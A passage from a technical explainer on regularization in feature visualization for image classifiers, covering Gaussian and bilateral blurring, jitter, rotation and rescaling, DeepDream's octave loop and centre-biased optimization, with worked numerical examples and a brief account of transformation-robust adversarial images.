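| π | 2 pixels | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |

If the gradient contains equal amounts of all four waves, the wave at π/8 ends up about 1,700 times as strong as the wave at π. At σ = 0.5 the ratio is 125. This fits the gorilla images from Yosinski and colleagues, where the combination with the wider blur tended to show lower frequencies.

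The gradient probably doesn't contain equal amounts of high and low frequencies. Yosinski and colleagues compared edge filters in the first layer of four separately trained networks to support their idea that networks need larger weights on high-frequency filters. The five filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on the ImageNet validation images, and the five with the highest had 5.4. If later layers fully compensated for this difference, the gradient could be about 17 times as strong at high frequencies as at low ones. Even then, a blur of width 1 would leave the wave at π/8 about 100 times as strong as the wave at π.

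These figures also depend on how the blur is implemented and when the run stops. The formula for T assumes an ideal Gaussian. A filter that samples the bell curve at whole pixels lets through about twice as much of the finest wave at σ = 1, which lowers the ratio from 1,700 to about 850. With a blur every fourth step, the image accumulates four unblurred gradient steps between blurs. If the run ends just before a blur, the wave at π/8 is only 13 times as strong as the wave at π, and the image looks far noisier than it would just after the blur.

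A uniform colour has the lowest frequency, ω = 0. Its T is 1, so the gain is infinite and blurring doesn't limit the image's average brightness or tint. Blurring also barely limits broad shading. A wave that repeats every 64 pixels needs about 144 blurs of width 1 to get halfway to its resting amplitude, which is more than a typical run includes. Blurring therefore can't replace a limit on pixel values.

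### The equivalent penalty

*Feature Visualization* points out that blurring at every step amounts to an L2 penalty on the Fourier components, weighted by frequency. The resting condition gives the exact form. When the image has stopped changing, the gradient for each wave is G = ((1 − T)/(ηT)) X. This is the slope of

R(x) = (1/2η) Σ_ω (exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1) |X(ω)|²

so the image satisfies the condition for a maximum of a(x) − R(x). The argument doesn't need a constant gradient, only that the run has converged, so it also holds for non-linear units.

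For low frequencies, exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1 is close to σ²ω²/2, so the blurring penalty on each wave is proportional to ω²|X|². The β = 2 term has the same form, because the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in a slow wave also grow with ω². Blurring and the quadratic "total variation" of Mahendran and Vedaldi are therefore nearly the same regularizer for broad shapes, but blurring penalizes fine detail more. With σ = 1 and the two penalties matched at low frequencies, blurring penalizes the finest wave about 70 times as heavily.

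As with L2 decay, halving the step size η doubles the equivalent penalty, so a blur width is hard to interpret without the step size and the interval between blurs.

### Reducing the smoothing during a run

With a single blur width for the whole run, reducing noise makes the image blurrier. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this trade-off in 2016 by starting with a large width and gradually reducing it. They judged that this method, combined with random shifts of the image, worked as well as total variation.

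They give two reasons: smoothing helps the optimization find local maxima with more global structure, and a small radius at the end removes most of the blurriness that the early steps caused. The resting gain illustrates the first reason. With σ = 3, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels has a gain of about 1, and one that repeats every 4 pixels has a gain of about 0.00002, so only broad shapes can form at this stage. When σ falls to 0.5, the 4-pixel wave has a gain of 2.77 and the details fill in, but the gradient now depends on the shapes that are already there. A detail that fits an existing outline may raise the response more than the same detail elsewhere.

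The same paper uses such a schedule with total variation to get one object in the middle of the image instead of many fragments. In preliminary experiments, a very strong blur or TV weight had often produced a single, centred, blurry object. The schedule therefore begins with heavy smoothing and relaxes it over three phases of 150 iterations each, while the image grows by 20% at the start of each new phase. λ is 0.001, 0.08 and 2 in the three phases, and the learning rate is 11, 6 and 1. Two short phases then sharpen the result, mostly at the centre.

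If we take the learning rate as η, the equivalent penalty on total variation has weight 1/(λη). This weight falls from about 91 in the first phase to 2 in the second and 0.5 in the third, a reduction by a factor of about 180. The reduction is smaller than the 2,000-fold increase in λ because the learning rate also falls. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the lower learning rate keeps the optimization on the object from the first phase and reduces the chance of new fragments.

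Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why heavy smoothing gives a single object. For total variation, one plausible reason is that the penalty grows with the total length of the outlines in an image. A second ostrich head adds its own outline, which increases the penalty even if each head looks perfectly smooth. At a low weight, the extra response outweighs the added penalty, but at a high weight it may not. A strong blur prevents small copies from forming. Nguyen and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee a single object, and they judged the images by eye.

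### Bilateral filters

Another way around the choice between noise and blurriness is a filter that recognizes edges and leaves them alone. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours as a Gaussian blur does, but it also takes their colours into account. The weight of pixel j in the new value of pixel i is proportional to

exp(−d²/2σ_s²) · exp(−(x_i − x_j)²/2σ_r²)

where d is the distance between the two pixels. The first factor is the ordinary blur, with width σ_s. The second factor reduces the weight of pixels whose brightness differs from that of pixel i by much more than σ_r.

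With σ_r = 0.2, for instance, a neighbour that differs by 0.1 keeps 88% of its ordinary weight, and a neighbour that differs by 1 keeps less than 0.001%. The filter therefore averages a pixel next to a strong edge almost entirely with pixels on its own side, which removes the faint noise on both sides and leaves the edge in place.

Tyka (2016), in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, applied the idea to GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet classifier from Google. He chose the filter because it removes noise but keeps edges, and showed images for seven classes, including a tarantula, a pelican and an artichoke. He credited Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters such as Gaussian blurs to regularize images of single classes. *Feature Visualization* lists Øygard's method as blurring the gradient rather than the image.

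The page is a short blog post that lists no parameters and doesn't compare the filter with plain blurring, and Tyka made some of the images for an art show. His method also shifted the image at random, so the filter doesn't account for all of the images' quality. *Feature Visualization* describes bilateral filtering as only a slight improvement over blurring.

The formula suggests why the gain is limited. The filter identifies edges by contrast alone, so it also preserves noise that has enough contrast. A single pixel of value 1 on a background of 0 has no neighbours of similar brightness, so the filter leaves it nearly unchanged. In activation maximization, the filter presumably still suppresses such noise because the noise starts out faint. While the differences are much smaller than σ_r, the filter acts like an ordinary blur and removes fine patterns before they can grow. If large gradient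 steps raise a pattern's contrast above σ_r between two applications, the filter will preserve it from then on. If σ_r is larger than most of the contrasts in the image, however, the filter blurs most edges too.

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, may have run into this second failure. They trained small convolutional networks on MRI scans of the brain. For one task they drew artificial square lesions into about half of the scans, and the network learned to detect them with 99.35% accuracy. They then tried two edge-preserving smoothers, total variation denoising and a switching bilateral filter, on a channel in the network's fifth layer. The switching bilateral filter compares each pixel with the median of its close neighbours and replaces only the pixels it identifies as noise, so it can also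 remove isolated bright pixels.

Total variation smoothed the image subtly, most visibly in high-contrast areas. The bilateral filter smoothed it too drastically, which Eitel and colleagues suspected was due to the low pixel values in the background. Low values would mean small contrasts, and a filter tuned for larger ones would average across them. The comparison covers only one channel and one choice of settings, so it doesn't show which method is better in general, but it suggests that bilateral filter settings may not carry over from photographs to other kinds of images.

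### Edges and textures lost with the noise

All of these methods treat fine, rapid changes as noise, though in photographs they often aren't. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalizing high frequencies also discourages legitimate features such as edges. A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, and its sharpness comes from the highest ones, which a blur removes first. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect in the images of Yosinski and colleagues, which they considered overly blurry because the sharp edges were gone.

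Edge-preserving methods recover only some of this. Total variation at β = 1 and bilateral filters keep strong, isolated edges, but they treat fine texture such as fur, grass or woven cloth like faint noise, because it consists of many narrow, low-contrast stripes. By the formula for the bar, a stripe one pixel wide loses 20 times as much contrast as one 20 pixels wide. The result is typically a clear outline around a surface that is too smooth.

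This matters most for units that respond to texture. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit that seems to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its optimized image shows two eyes and downward curves. Further images, and photographs that excite the unit, showed that it responds mainly to fur texture. One of the photographs shows a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The optimized images were made without heavy smoothing. A strong blur would weaken the fur but keep the broad shape of the head, making the wrong interpretation look more convincing.

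The resting gains show how large this distortion can be. Suppose a linear unit responds equally to stripes 4 pixels apart and to broad shading that repeats every 16 pixels, so its gradient contains both waves in equal amounts. With a blur of width 1 after every step, the shading ends up about 30 times as strong as the stripes. A viewer would conclude from the image that the unit detects shading, even though it responds just as strongly to the stripes.

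Running the optimization at several blur widths can reveal such a case. If a texture present at a small width disappears at a larger one and the response drops sharply, the texture probably helps drive the unit. If the response hardly changes, the texture contributed little. The test is less informative for the finest patterns, because real texture at that scale and noise from strides and pooling can both raise the response, and a smoothness measure cannot distinguish them.

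## Random shifts, rotations and rescaling during optimization

Transformation robustness means requiring an optimized image to excite a unit under small random shifts, rotations and rescalings. Shifting the image by a pixel or two can help distinguish real texture from noise, because a unit that detects fur will usually still respond when the fur moves slightly, while much of the noise raises the response only at one exact position. Of these transformations, random shifts (jitter) were used first, in DeepDream, Google's 2015 method for exaggerating the patterns a network detects in an image.

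### The expected activation

Let t be a transformation, such as a shift by three pixels, that a program draws at random from a chosen set. Instead of the response to a single image, one maximizes the average response to all its transformed versions:

x* = argmax (E_t[a(t(x))] − R(x))

E_t is the average over t, and R(x) is any penalty we want to keep, such as total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this objective with random shifts. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version, called expectation over transformation, to build images that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

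With shifts of 0 to 7 pixels along each axis, the exact average would take 64 runs of the network for every update. The usual shortcut is to draw one transformation per step. Suppose a step draws a shift of three pixels to the left. The program makes a shifted copy of the image, which moves pixel 10 of each row to position 7. It runs the network on this copy, and backpropagation gives the copy's gradient. If the gradient at position 7 of a row is positive, the update brightens pixel 10 of that row in the original image. The program discards the shifted copy, and the next step draws a new shift.

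Rotation and rescaling work the same way but need interpolation, because transformed pixels rarely land on the grid. A pixel in the rotated copy might be 70% one original pixel and 30% its neighbour. Backpropagation uses the same weights, so a gradient of 1 at that pixel contributes 0.7 to the gradient of the first original pixel and 0.3 to that of the second. In matrix form, if t(x) = Ax and g is the gradient with respect to the transformed copy, the gradient with respect to x is Aᵀg.

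The gradient from a single transformation can differ a lot from the average gradient over all transformations, but these deviations tend to cancel over many steps. Averaging over several transformations within each step reduces them further but takes more computation. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 rendered views per step for three-dimensional objects. Because new views take a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next.

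### Noise tied to the sampling grid

The checkerboard patterns that strides and pooling create in the gradient are easiest to see in one dimension. If a layer's filters are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, they cover pixels 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and so on, so each even-numbered pixel lies under two filter positions and each odd-numbered pixel under one. If all the weights are 1 and every position contributes equally to the response, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. This is a constant 1.5 plus a stripe of ±0.5 that comes entirely from the spacing of the filters. AlexNet's first layer has the same unevenness. Its filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so three of every four pixels in a row lie under three filter positions and the fourth lies under two.

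Without jitter, the stripe falls on the same pixels at every step, so after 100 steps with a step size of 1 it has grown to ±50. Now suppose each step shifts the image by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability. The gradient for the original image is 2, 1, 2, 1 without a shift and 1, 2, 1, 2 after a shift of 1, so it averages 1.5 everywhere. In an actual run of 100 steps, the counts of the two shifts typically differ by about 10, which leaves a stripe of ±5, a tenth of its size without jitter.

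Broader patterns are harder to remove. If the shifts 0 to T − 1 are equally likely, averaging multiplies the strength of a grid-locked stripe that repeats every P pixels by

|sin(πT/P) / (T sin(π/P))|

For shifts of 0 or 1 pixel, T is 2 and the formula simplifies to cos(π/P). A stripe with a period of 2 pixels disappears, while one with a period of 16 keeps 98% of its strength, because moving it by one pixel hardly changes where its light and dark parts fall. Larger shifts reach broader stripes:

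| Stripe repeats every | Left after shifts of 0–1 | Left after shifts of 0–7 | Left after shifts of 0–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 71% | 0% | 3% |
| 8 pixels | 92% | 0% | 4% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 64% | 4% |
| 32 pixels | 99.5% | 90% | 22% |

### How jitter differs from blurring

For a linear unit with response w·x, averaging over the T possible jitter shifts replaces w with the average of T shifted copies of itself, which is w blurred by a flat window T pixels wide. Shifts of 0 to 7 pixels (T = 8) would therefore erase any texture that repeats every 2, 4 or 8 pixels, even one the unit detects.

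Pooling changes how jitter affects striped patterns. On a row of pixels that alternates between 1 and −1, a filter with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 has a response of 4 when the two line up and −4 after a shift of one pixel. A unit that consists of this filter without pooling has an average response of 0 under jitter, so adding the stripes to the image doesn't raise its average response.

A unit that instead takes the larger of the filter's responses at two neighbouring positions has an average response of 4, because one of the two responses is always 4. After a shift, the other position has the larger response, and pooling passes the gradient back through it. In the original image, the update again brightens the bright pixels and darkens the dark ones, so the stripe keeps growing.

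Jitter removes this stripe only for the unit whose response depends on the exact position, whereas a Gaussian blur would weaken it by the same factor for both units. Class units should behave more like the pooled unit, because they come after several pooling layers and a photograph generally keeps its class after a small shift. Neurons in the first layers resemble the single filter, so jitter can blur the images optimized for them. Jitter does not remove noise that excites a unit at every offset, just as it does not remove real texture.

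Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that jitter helps because the early layers of a deep network drastically reduce the resolution of their input, and jitter counterbalances this by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation. For example, AlexNet's first layer applies its filters only at every fourth offset, and shifting the image by one, two or three pixels covers the offsets in between. In their images for AlexNet's tree frog class, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

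### How far to shift

Mahendran and Vedaldi based the size of the shifts on the unit's depth. They shifted the image by 0 to T − 1 pixels, where T is a quarter of the layer's stride, rounded to the nearest whole number. In AlexNet, the class units have a stride of 32 pixels, so T is 8 and the shifts range from 0 to 7 pixels. The third to fifth convolutional layers have a stride of 16, so T is 4. The first layer has a stride of 4, so T is 1 and the image doesn't move.

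Shifts of 0 to 7 pixels completely remove grid-locked stripes that repeat every 2, 4 or 8 pixels, but leave 64% of a stripe with a period of 16 and 90% of one with a period of 32 (see the table above). AlexNet's cumulative stride grows from 4 to 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so these shifts remove the noise from the early layers and leave much of the coarser pattern from the later ones. Shifts spanning a full stride of 32 pixels would cancel all of these patterns, because each period divides 32.

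A larger shift can move the pattern out of a single neuron's receptive field if that field is small. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer depends on an area 11 pixels wide, so a shift of 11 pixels moves the pattern entirely outside it. A whole channel is less sensitive to shifts because the pattern then falls under another neuron with the same filter. *Feature Visualization* mostly shows channels, so its shifts of up to 16 pixels are less disruptive than they would be for single neurons.

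Nguyen and colleagues shifted the image much further in their 2016 work on units with several kinds of preferred image. They optimized a 272 × 272 pixel canvas and showed the network a random 227 × 227 pixel window of it at each step. The window had 46 possible positions in each direction, or 2,116 in total. Averaged over these positions, even a stripe pattern locked to the network's grid with a period of 32 pixels keeps only 22% of its strength.

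As a side effect, the canvas concentrates updates at its centre. The central 182 × 182 pixels appear in every window and so are updated at every step, but a corner pixel appears in only one of the 2,116 windows and may not be updated at all during a run. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened this bias in their method for producing a single centred object by allowing only windows centred within a small square in the middle of the canvas.

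Small random shifts (jitter) may be enough to reduce the finest noise. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, visualized filters in networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They varied the jitter from 0 to 20 pixels and found that 2 or 3 pixels reduced high-frequency noise and made shapes clearer. Jitter had the most pronounced effect of the regularizers they varied, which included total variation. For their final images they shifted by about 8 pixels and rotated by about 10°. They judged the images by eye and write that it remains unclear whether the shapes faithfully reflect what the filters detect.

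Jitter seems to add less when another regularizer already removes fine noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that images made with total variation alone looked as good as those made with total variation and jitter. Their smoothing step would already have removed most of the stripes that jitter averages out. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who used the weaker smoothing of the β = 2 penalty, did see an improvement from jitter.

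Random shifts, or jitter, may slightly reduce accuracy at the end of a run because each update is still computed at a different shift. For feature inversion, where accuracy matters most, Mahendran and Vedaldi switched jitter off after 300 steps and ran another 50 with a learning rate ten times lower. The reconstruction error fell slightly, but the images looked much the same. They did not use this final phase for activation maximization.

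### What rotation and rescaling add

A shift moves every pixel by the same distance. A rotation by an angle θ around the centre moves a point at distance r by 2r sin(θ/2). In an image 224 pixels wide, the middle of each edge is 112 pixels from the centre, and a 5° rotation moves it by about 9.8 pixels. Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.05 moves the same point by 5.6 pixels. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves by 0.9 pixels under the same rotation and 0.5 pixels under the same enlargement. Rotation and rescaling therefore do little against noise aligned with the pixel grid in the middle of the image, and need to be combined with random shifts.

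Rotation and rescaling change a pattern's direction and spacing, which jitter leaves alone. Suppose a unit responds strongly to exactly vertical stripes spaced exactly 4 pixels apart, wherever they are. Such stripes can still produce a strong response under any amount of jitter. But rotating them by 5° moves them out of line with their original position by one full stripe over a length of 46 pixels, and enlarging them by a factor of 1.05 puts them out of step by one stripe over a width of 84 pixels. If the unit depends on the exact pattern across a wide area, both changes reduce its response, and the average response no longer favours the stripes.

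The same rotation has little effect on broad shapes. Stripes 32 pixels apart would drift by one full stripe only over a distance of 366 pixels, which is more than the width of the image. So rotation and rescaling also penalize fine patterns most, but only those that a unit responds to at a single angle or size.

Interpolation also smooths the image somewhat. A pixel sampled halfway between neighbours with values 1 and −1 becomes 0. The finest patterns therefore lose contrast in most rotated or rescaled copies before the network processes those copies, whether or not the unit detects the patterns.

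### The 2017 sequence

Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 optimization steps, each of which applies the following operations in order:

1. Pad the image with a border of 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
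6. Crop the padding.

The padding prevents artifacts at the edges. Shifts and rotations bring areas from outside the image into view, which the program has to fill. A convolutional network can also detect the edge itself, since many layers surround their input with zeros. With padding, the edge of the optimized image appears in a slightly different place at each step, so the optimization can't exploit a fixed distance between a pixel and the edge. The final crop removes the extra border.

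There are five scales and eleven angles, so on average only one step in 55, or about 47 steps in the whole run, leaves both the size and the angle unchanged. The two shifts nearly add up to a single shift of up to 24 pixels, because the rotation between them has little effect. Turning a 16-pixel shift by 5° moves its endpoint by only 1.4 pixels. However, extreme total shifts are rarer than moderate ones, since both draws have to be extreme.

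Lucid, the open-source library released with the article, also uses much smaller shifts. One set of transformations for a 64 × 64 pixel image has a padding of 2 pixels, a shift of at most one pixel and rotations of up to 5°. The 21 possible scale factors run from 0.91 to 1.1, about twice the range of the 2017 list. The largest rotation moves a point at the middle of an edge, 32 pixels from the centre, by 2.8 pixels, and the largest enlargement moves it by 3.2. Most of the movement near the edges therefore comes from rotation and rescaling, and the centre hardly moves.

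*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations seem very effective, especially when combined with a more general constraint on high frequencies. The optimization that produced the published images also had such a constraint, because it adjusted the strengths of waves instead of individual pixels, so the images' quality can't be credited to the six operations alone.

### Colours, repeated objects and thin lines

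Nguyen and colleagues found that jitter often produces crisp images but doesn't correct unnatural colours or prevent repeated fragments that never form a whole. Both limits follow from the objective. Shifting, rotating or rescaling an image doesn't change a green tint, so the average response to transformed copies of a tinted image is as high as the response to the tinted image itself.

Jitter does not discourage repeated fragments, because each shift moves them all together. If two ostrich heads excite a class unit more than one does, they still do so three pixels further to the left. On a large canvas with a moving window, jitter might even encourage copies, because a head near the edge of the canvas falls outside some windows and a second head elsewhere keeps the response up. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but their jittered images contain many such repetitions.

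Rotation can also distort the image for a unit that is sensitive to orientation. For example, a linear unit might detect a thin, straight line 100 pixels long at one angle. Averaged over rotations between −5° and 5°, its gradient is a fan of lines that cross in the middle. The centre stays sharp, while the ends, 50 pixels out, spread over 4.4 pixels on either side. With rotations of up to 30°, they would spread over 26 pixels, and the optimized image would look like a bow tie. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to a wide range of angles.

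Rotation reduces a real unit's response more when the unit is more selective for orientation. Suppose the response follows a bell curve as a line turns away from the unit's preferred angle. If the response halves at 20°, a fixed line averages 98% of the peak response over the eleven rotations in the 2017 list. If it halves at 5°, the average is 78%, and a slightly fanned or curved shape may do better. *Feature Visualization* contains no test on orientation-selective units. A simple test would be to optimize the same unit with and without rotation, then measure its response to both images at the preferred angle.

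### Adversarial images that survive transformations

An image can excite a unit under all these transformations and still look like something else. Athalye and colleagues set out to make such images on purpose. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a small rotation or change of viewpoint, so they averaged over transformations as in activation maximization. They maximized

E_t[log P(y|t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖]

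where x is a photograph, x′ is the altered version and y is a wrong class. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The penalty keeps the altered image close to the photograph.

They took 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and chose a random wrong class for each. The transformations were far stronger than those in the 2017 list and included rotations of up to 22.5° in either direction, scale factors from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts to any position within the frame, changes in brightness and added noise. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier assigned the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of cases and the correct class in 0.9%. For the unaltered photographs under the same transformations, the figures were 0.01% and 70.0%.

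People could still identify the original object in all the altered images, and many of the alterations were imperceptible. The method also worked on physical objects. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, although it still looks like a turtle to a person. The next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so the network evidently associates something in the surface pattern with guns in general.

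These results show that an image can be robust to transformations without being natural or readable. They are weaker evidence about what activation maximization produces in practice. Athalye and colleagues started from photographs and penalized any visible change to them, which forced the optimization towards patterns that people can't see. A search that starts from noise has no such penalty, so it can just as well raise the response by producing a large, obvious rifle.

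A wider range of transformations makes hidden patterns harder to build. Athalye and colleagues found that fooling the classifier under more transformations generally takes a larger alteration. For example, an alteration that only has to survive rotations of up to 30° can be smaller than one that has to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling together. But one can't widen the range indefinitely. No image could be robust to a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value, and much weaker transformations would already remove features that the unit depends on, such as the exact angle of a line.

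## DeepDream, coarse-to-fine optimization and gradient filtering

DeepDream, which introduced jitter, also changes the image's size during optimization. It starts with a small copy and moves up to full size in stages, so broad shapes form before fine detail. Later work combined this idea with smoothing. Other researchers filtered the gradient rather than the image, but it is less clear that this constrains the result at all.

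### The 2015 posts

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted the image towards classes such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics of photographs, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for the dumbbell class included muscular arms, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arms must have come from the network, since a constraint on neighbouring pixels can't produce them.

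DeepDream started with a photograph and amplified whatever a selected layer detected in it, rather than a chosen class. Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added whole objects. If part of a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it look more like one, which strengthened the network's response to birds on the next pass. The photograph also influenced what appeared. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

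The post shows results but doesn't describe octaves or jitter. Both appear in the code, which the same team released two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The code is in Google's *deepdream* repository, which has been read-only since December 2023.

### The loop step by step

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet and by default targets a layer in the middle of the network. It follows the gradient of

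L(x) = ½ Σ_k a_k(x)²

where k runs over every neuron in the layer. The gradient is Σ_k a_k ∂a_k/∂x, so each neuron counts in proportion to how active it already is, and a neuron at zero contributes nothing.

Suppose two neurons respond linearly and equally strongly to unrelated patterns, and their activations are 3 and 1. Under the squared objective with a step size of 0.1, each activation grows by 10% per step, so after ten steps they reach 7.8 and 2.6. Maximizing the plain sum would instead add 1 to each, giving 4 and 2. The squared objective therefore widens the gap from 2 to 5.2, which explains how a cloud that faintly resembles a bird can come to look like one.

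The objective covers a whole layer, so a viewer can't attribute a dog's face in the result to any one channel. The notebook suggests trying other objectives, such as a subset of the activations. If the objective is a single unit's activation, the same loop performs ordinary activation maximization.

The program runs as follows:

1. Shrink the photograph by a factor of 1.4 three times, which gives four sizes, or octaves. Create an empty "detail" image at the smallest size.
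2. Add the detail image to the photograph at the current size.
3. Shift the sum by a random number of pixels from −32 to 32 in each direction. Pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.
4. Compute the gradient, scale it so that its entries have an average size of 1.5 brightness levels (out of 255), and add it to the image.
5. Undo the shift and move any value outside the range from 0 to 255 back to the nearest limit.
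6. After ten rounds of steps 3 to 5, subtract the photograph at that size. What remains is the new detail image. Enlarge it to the next size and return to step 2.

The example photograph, a cloudy sky, is 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. Rounded to whole pixels, its octaves are:

| Octave | Width × height | Finest possible stripe, measured at full size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | repeats every 5.5 pixels |
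| 2 | 522 × 294 | repeats every 3.9 pixels |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | repeats every 2.8 pixels |
| 4 | 1,024 × 575 | repeats every 2 pixels |

Keeping the added patterns separate preserves the photograph. Each octave starts from a sharp copy of the photograph at that octave's size, and the program enlarges only the added patterns. The smallest copy has 78,330 pixels, or 13% of the original's 588,800, so enlarging the finished small image would blur the sky.

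Step 4 divides the gradient by the average size of its entries. Without this scaling, a step size that suited one layer could be far too large or too small for another, and steps would tend to grow as the activations grow, because the gradient does so with this objective. But the scaled step doesn't shrink near a maximum, as an ordinary gradient step would, so the run never settles and the number of steps determines how strong the effect is. Ten steps change the pixel values by at most 15 levels on average, and all four octaves together change them by at most about 60.

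The constraints in the DeepDream loop are the brightness limits, jitter, the octaves, the small number of steps and the starting photograph. The loop contains no blur and no penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

The notebook can also remove the photograph's influence by repeatedly feeding the output back in. Each time, it zooms in on the central 95% of the frame's width and runs the whole loop again. After 29 enlargements, the frame covers 23% of the original width, and after 100 it covers about 6 of the original 1,024 pixels. Some patterns appear more often than others. According to the notebook, these may have large basins of attraction, meaning that the search reaches them from many different starting images.

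Images generated this way from random noise depend on the octave sizes, the shifts and the number of steps as well as on the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that such images are purely the result of the network.

### Why starting small acts as a prior

A pixel grid can't hold a pattern that repeats more often than every two pixels. In DeepDream's first octave, this rules out any pattern that would repeat more often than every 5.5 pixels at full size. The search at this stage adjusts about 235,000 numbers instead of 1.8 million and can produce only fairly broad structure.

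The network's receptive fields are the same size in pixels in every octave. A neuron that depends on an area 150 pixels wide covers 40% of the picture's width in the first octave and 15% in the last. If it responds to dog faces, the first octave produces a large face. Later octaves can add smaller faces elsewhere, or eyes and fur inside the large one.

Details added later tend to fit the shapes already there, as they do when a blur narrows during the run. Later octaves are also unlikely to erase a high-contrast shape, because each can change the image by only 15 levels on average. A search that starts at full size has no outline to build on and can raise the response with fine patterns anywhere. The experiment with the face-selective brain region also began with small images and supports this account, though in a different kind of network.

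Enlarging the image also disrupts noise that depends on the network's sampling grid. Enlarging by a factor of 1.4 makes a stripe pattern that repeats every 2 pixels repeat every 2.8, so it no longer lines up with filters that move by a whole number of pixels.

Starting with a small image doesn't fully prevent fine noise, because the last octave runs at full resolution, where any pattern is possible again. It also doesn't prevent repetition, because DeepDream's objective adds up the responses at every position in the layer, so ten dog faces score higher than one.

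Audun Øygard adapted the method to single classes in a program called DeepDraw. He describes it in *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* as based on Google's code and on modifications by Kyle McDonald. One of the project's notebooks, *deepdraw mixing classes*, draws a gibbon and a poncho together on a canvas of nearly white noise. The canvas starts at 350 × 350 pixels and grows to 420 and then 504. The program blurs the image after every step and narrows the blur as the run goes on:

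| Canvas width | Steps | Blur width σ at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| 350 pixels | 190 | 2.5 to 0.78 |
| 420 pixels | 150 | 0.94 to 0.78 |
| 504 pixels | 150 | 0.94 to 0.44 |
| 504 pixels | 10 | 0.44 to 0.30 |

Each time the canvas is enlarged by a factor of 1.2, the blur widens by the same factor, from 0.78 to 0.94 pixels, so its width relative to the picture stays constant. For the last two stages, the program also switches its target to GoogLeNet's two additional classifiers, which are attached to earlier layers. Earlier layers respond to smaller patterns, so they are probably better suited to adding detail than to arranging a scene.

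Øygard used the same kind of narrowing blur in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) to visualize units inside networks. It worked well on the last of the five convolutional layers in VGG-S, where the images showed dog heads, a coastline and pitched roofs. On the deeper GoogLeNet and VGG-16, the results were much harder to interpret. The centre of a GoogLeNet image usually seemed to show what the unit detected, but random details filled the edges.

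His tentative explanation is that each layer discards information such as an object's pose, and that the optimization has to fill in this information for every layer, with inconsistent results. He didn't test this, and the networks differ in more than depth. But the comparison shows that a blur schedule that works on one network may fail on another.

### One object in the centre

Nguyen and colleagues tried to stop objects from repeating in the generated images. Earlier methods filled an image for the "beacon" class with lighthouses and pieces of lighthouses, while a typical training photograph shows only one. They explained that each gradient update both strengthens the objects already in the image and draws fragments of new ones, and that the optimizer can't separate the two changes.

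Their method, centre-biased regularization, therefore combines the decreasing total variation described earlier with a growing canvas and limits on changes away from the centre:

| Phase | Canvas | Smoothing weight λ | Steps | Where the updates go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 × 227 | 0.001 | 150 | The whole canvas |
| 2 | 272 × 272 | 0.08 | 150 | Windows near the centre |
| 3 | 327 × 327 | 2 | 150 | Windows near the centre |
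| 4 | 327 × 327 | – | 30 | The middle of the central window |
| 5 | 327 × 327 | – | 10 | The middle of windows anywhere |

A small λ means heavy smoothing. The paper gives no separate value of λ for the last two phases. In phase 1 the network receives the whole canvas, but in phase 3 it receives only a 227 × 227 pixel window. A centred window would leave a 50-pixel border without gradient updates, but the windows move slightly, so part of the border receives a few.

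In the last two phases, the program also crops the gradient from 227 × 227 entries for each colour to the central 127 × 127, or 31% of them, so a second object can't start to form outside this area. Phase 4 sharpens the object in the middle of the canvas. Phase 5 lets the window move anywhere to even out the sharpness between the centre and the edges. This phase lasts only ten steps, probably too few for new objects to develop.

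The resulting images have far fewer duplicated fragments. The image for the milk can class, for example, showed one can instead of many pieces, though without any surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues then combined the schedule with a different starting image, the average of 15 similar training photographs. For the milk can, this average contained a blurry brown surface, which the optimization turned into a table with a can on it.

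With such a starting image, adding the centre bias did not substantially improve the results. The average photograph already contains a rough layout, usually with one object in the middle, so the two remedies may have much the same effect. All of these comparisons were made by eye. The centre bias suits ImageNet because its photographs usually show one central object. If a unit responds most strongly to rows of fruit, an image with a single fruit would reflect the centre bias more than the unit's preference.

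### Filtering the gradient

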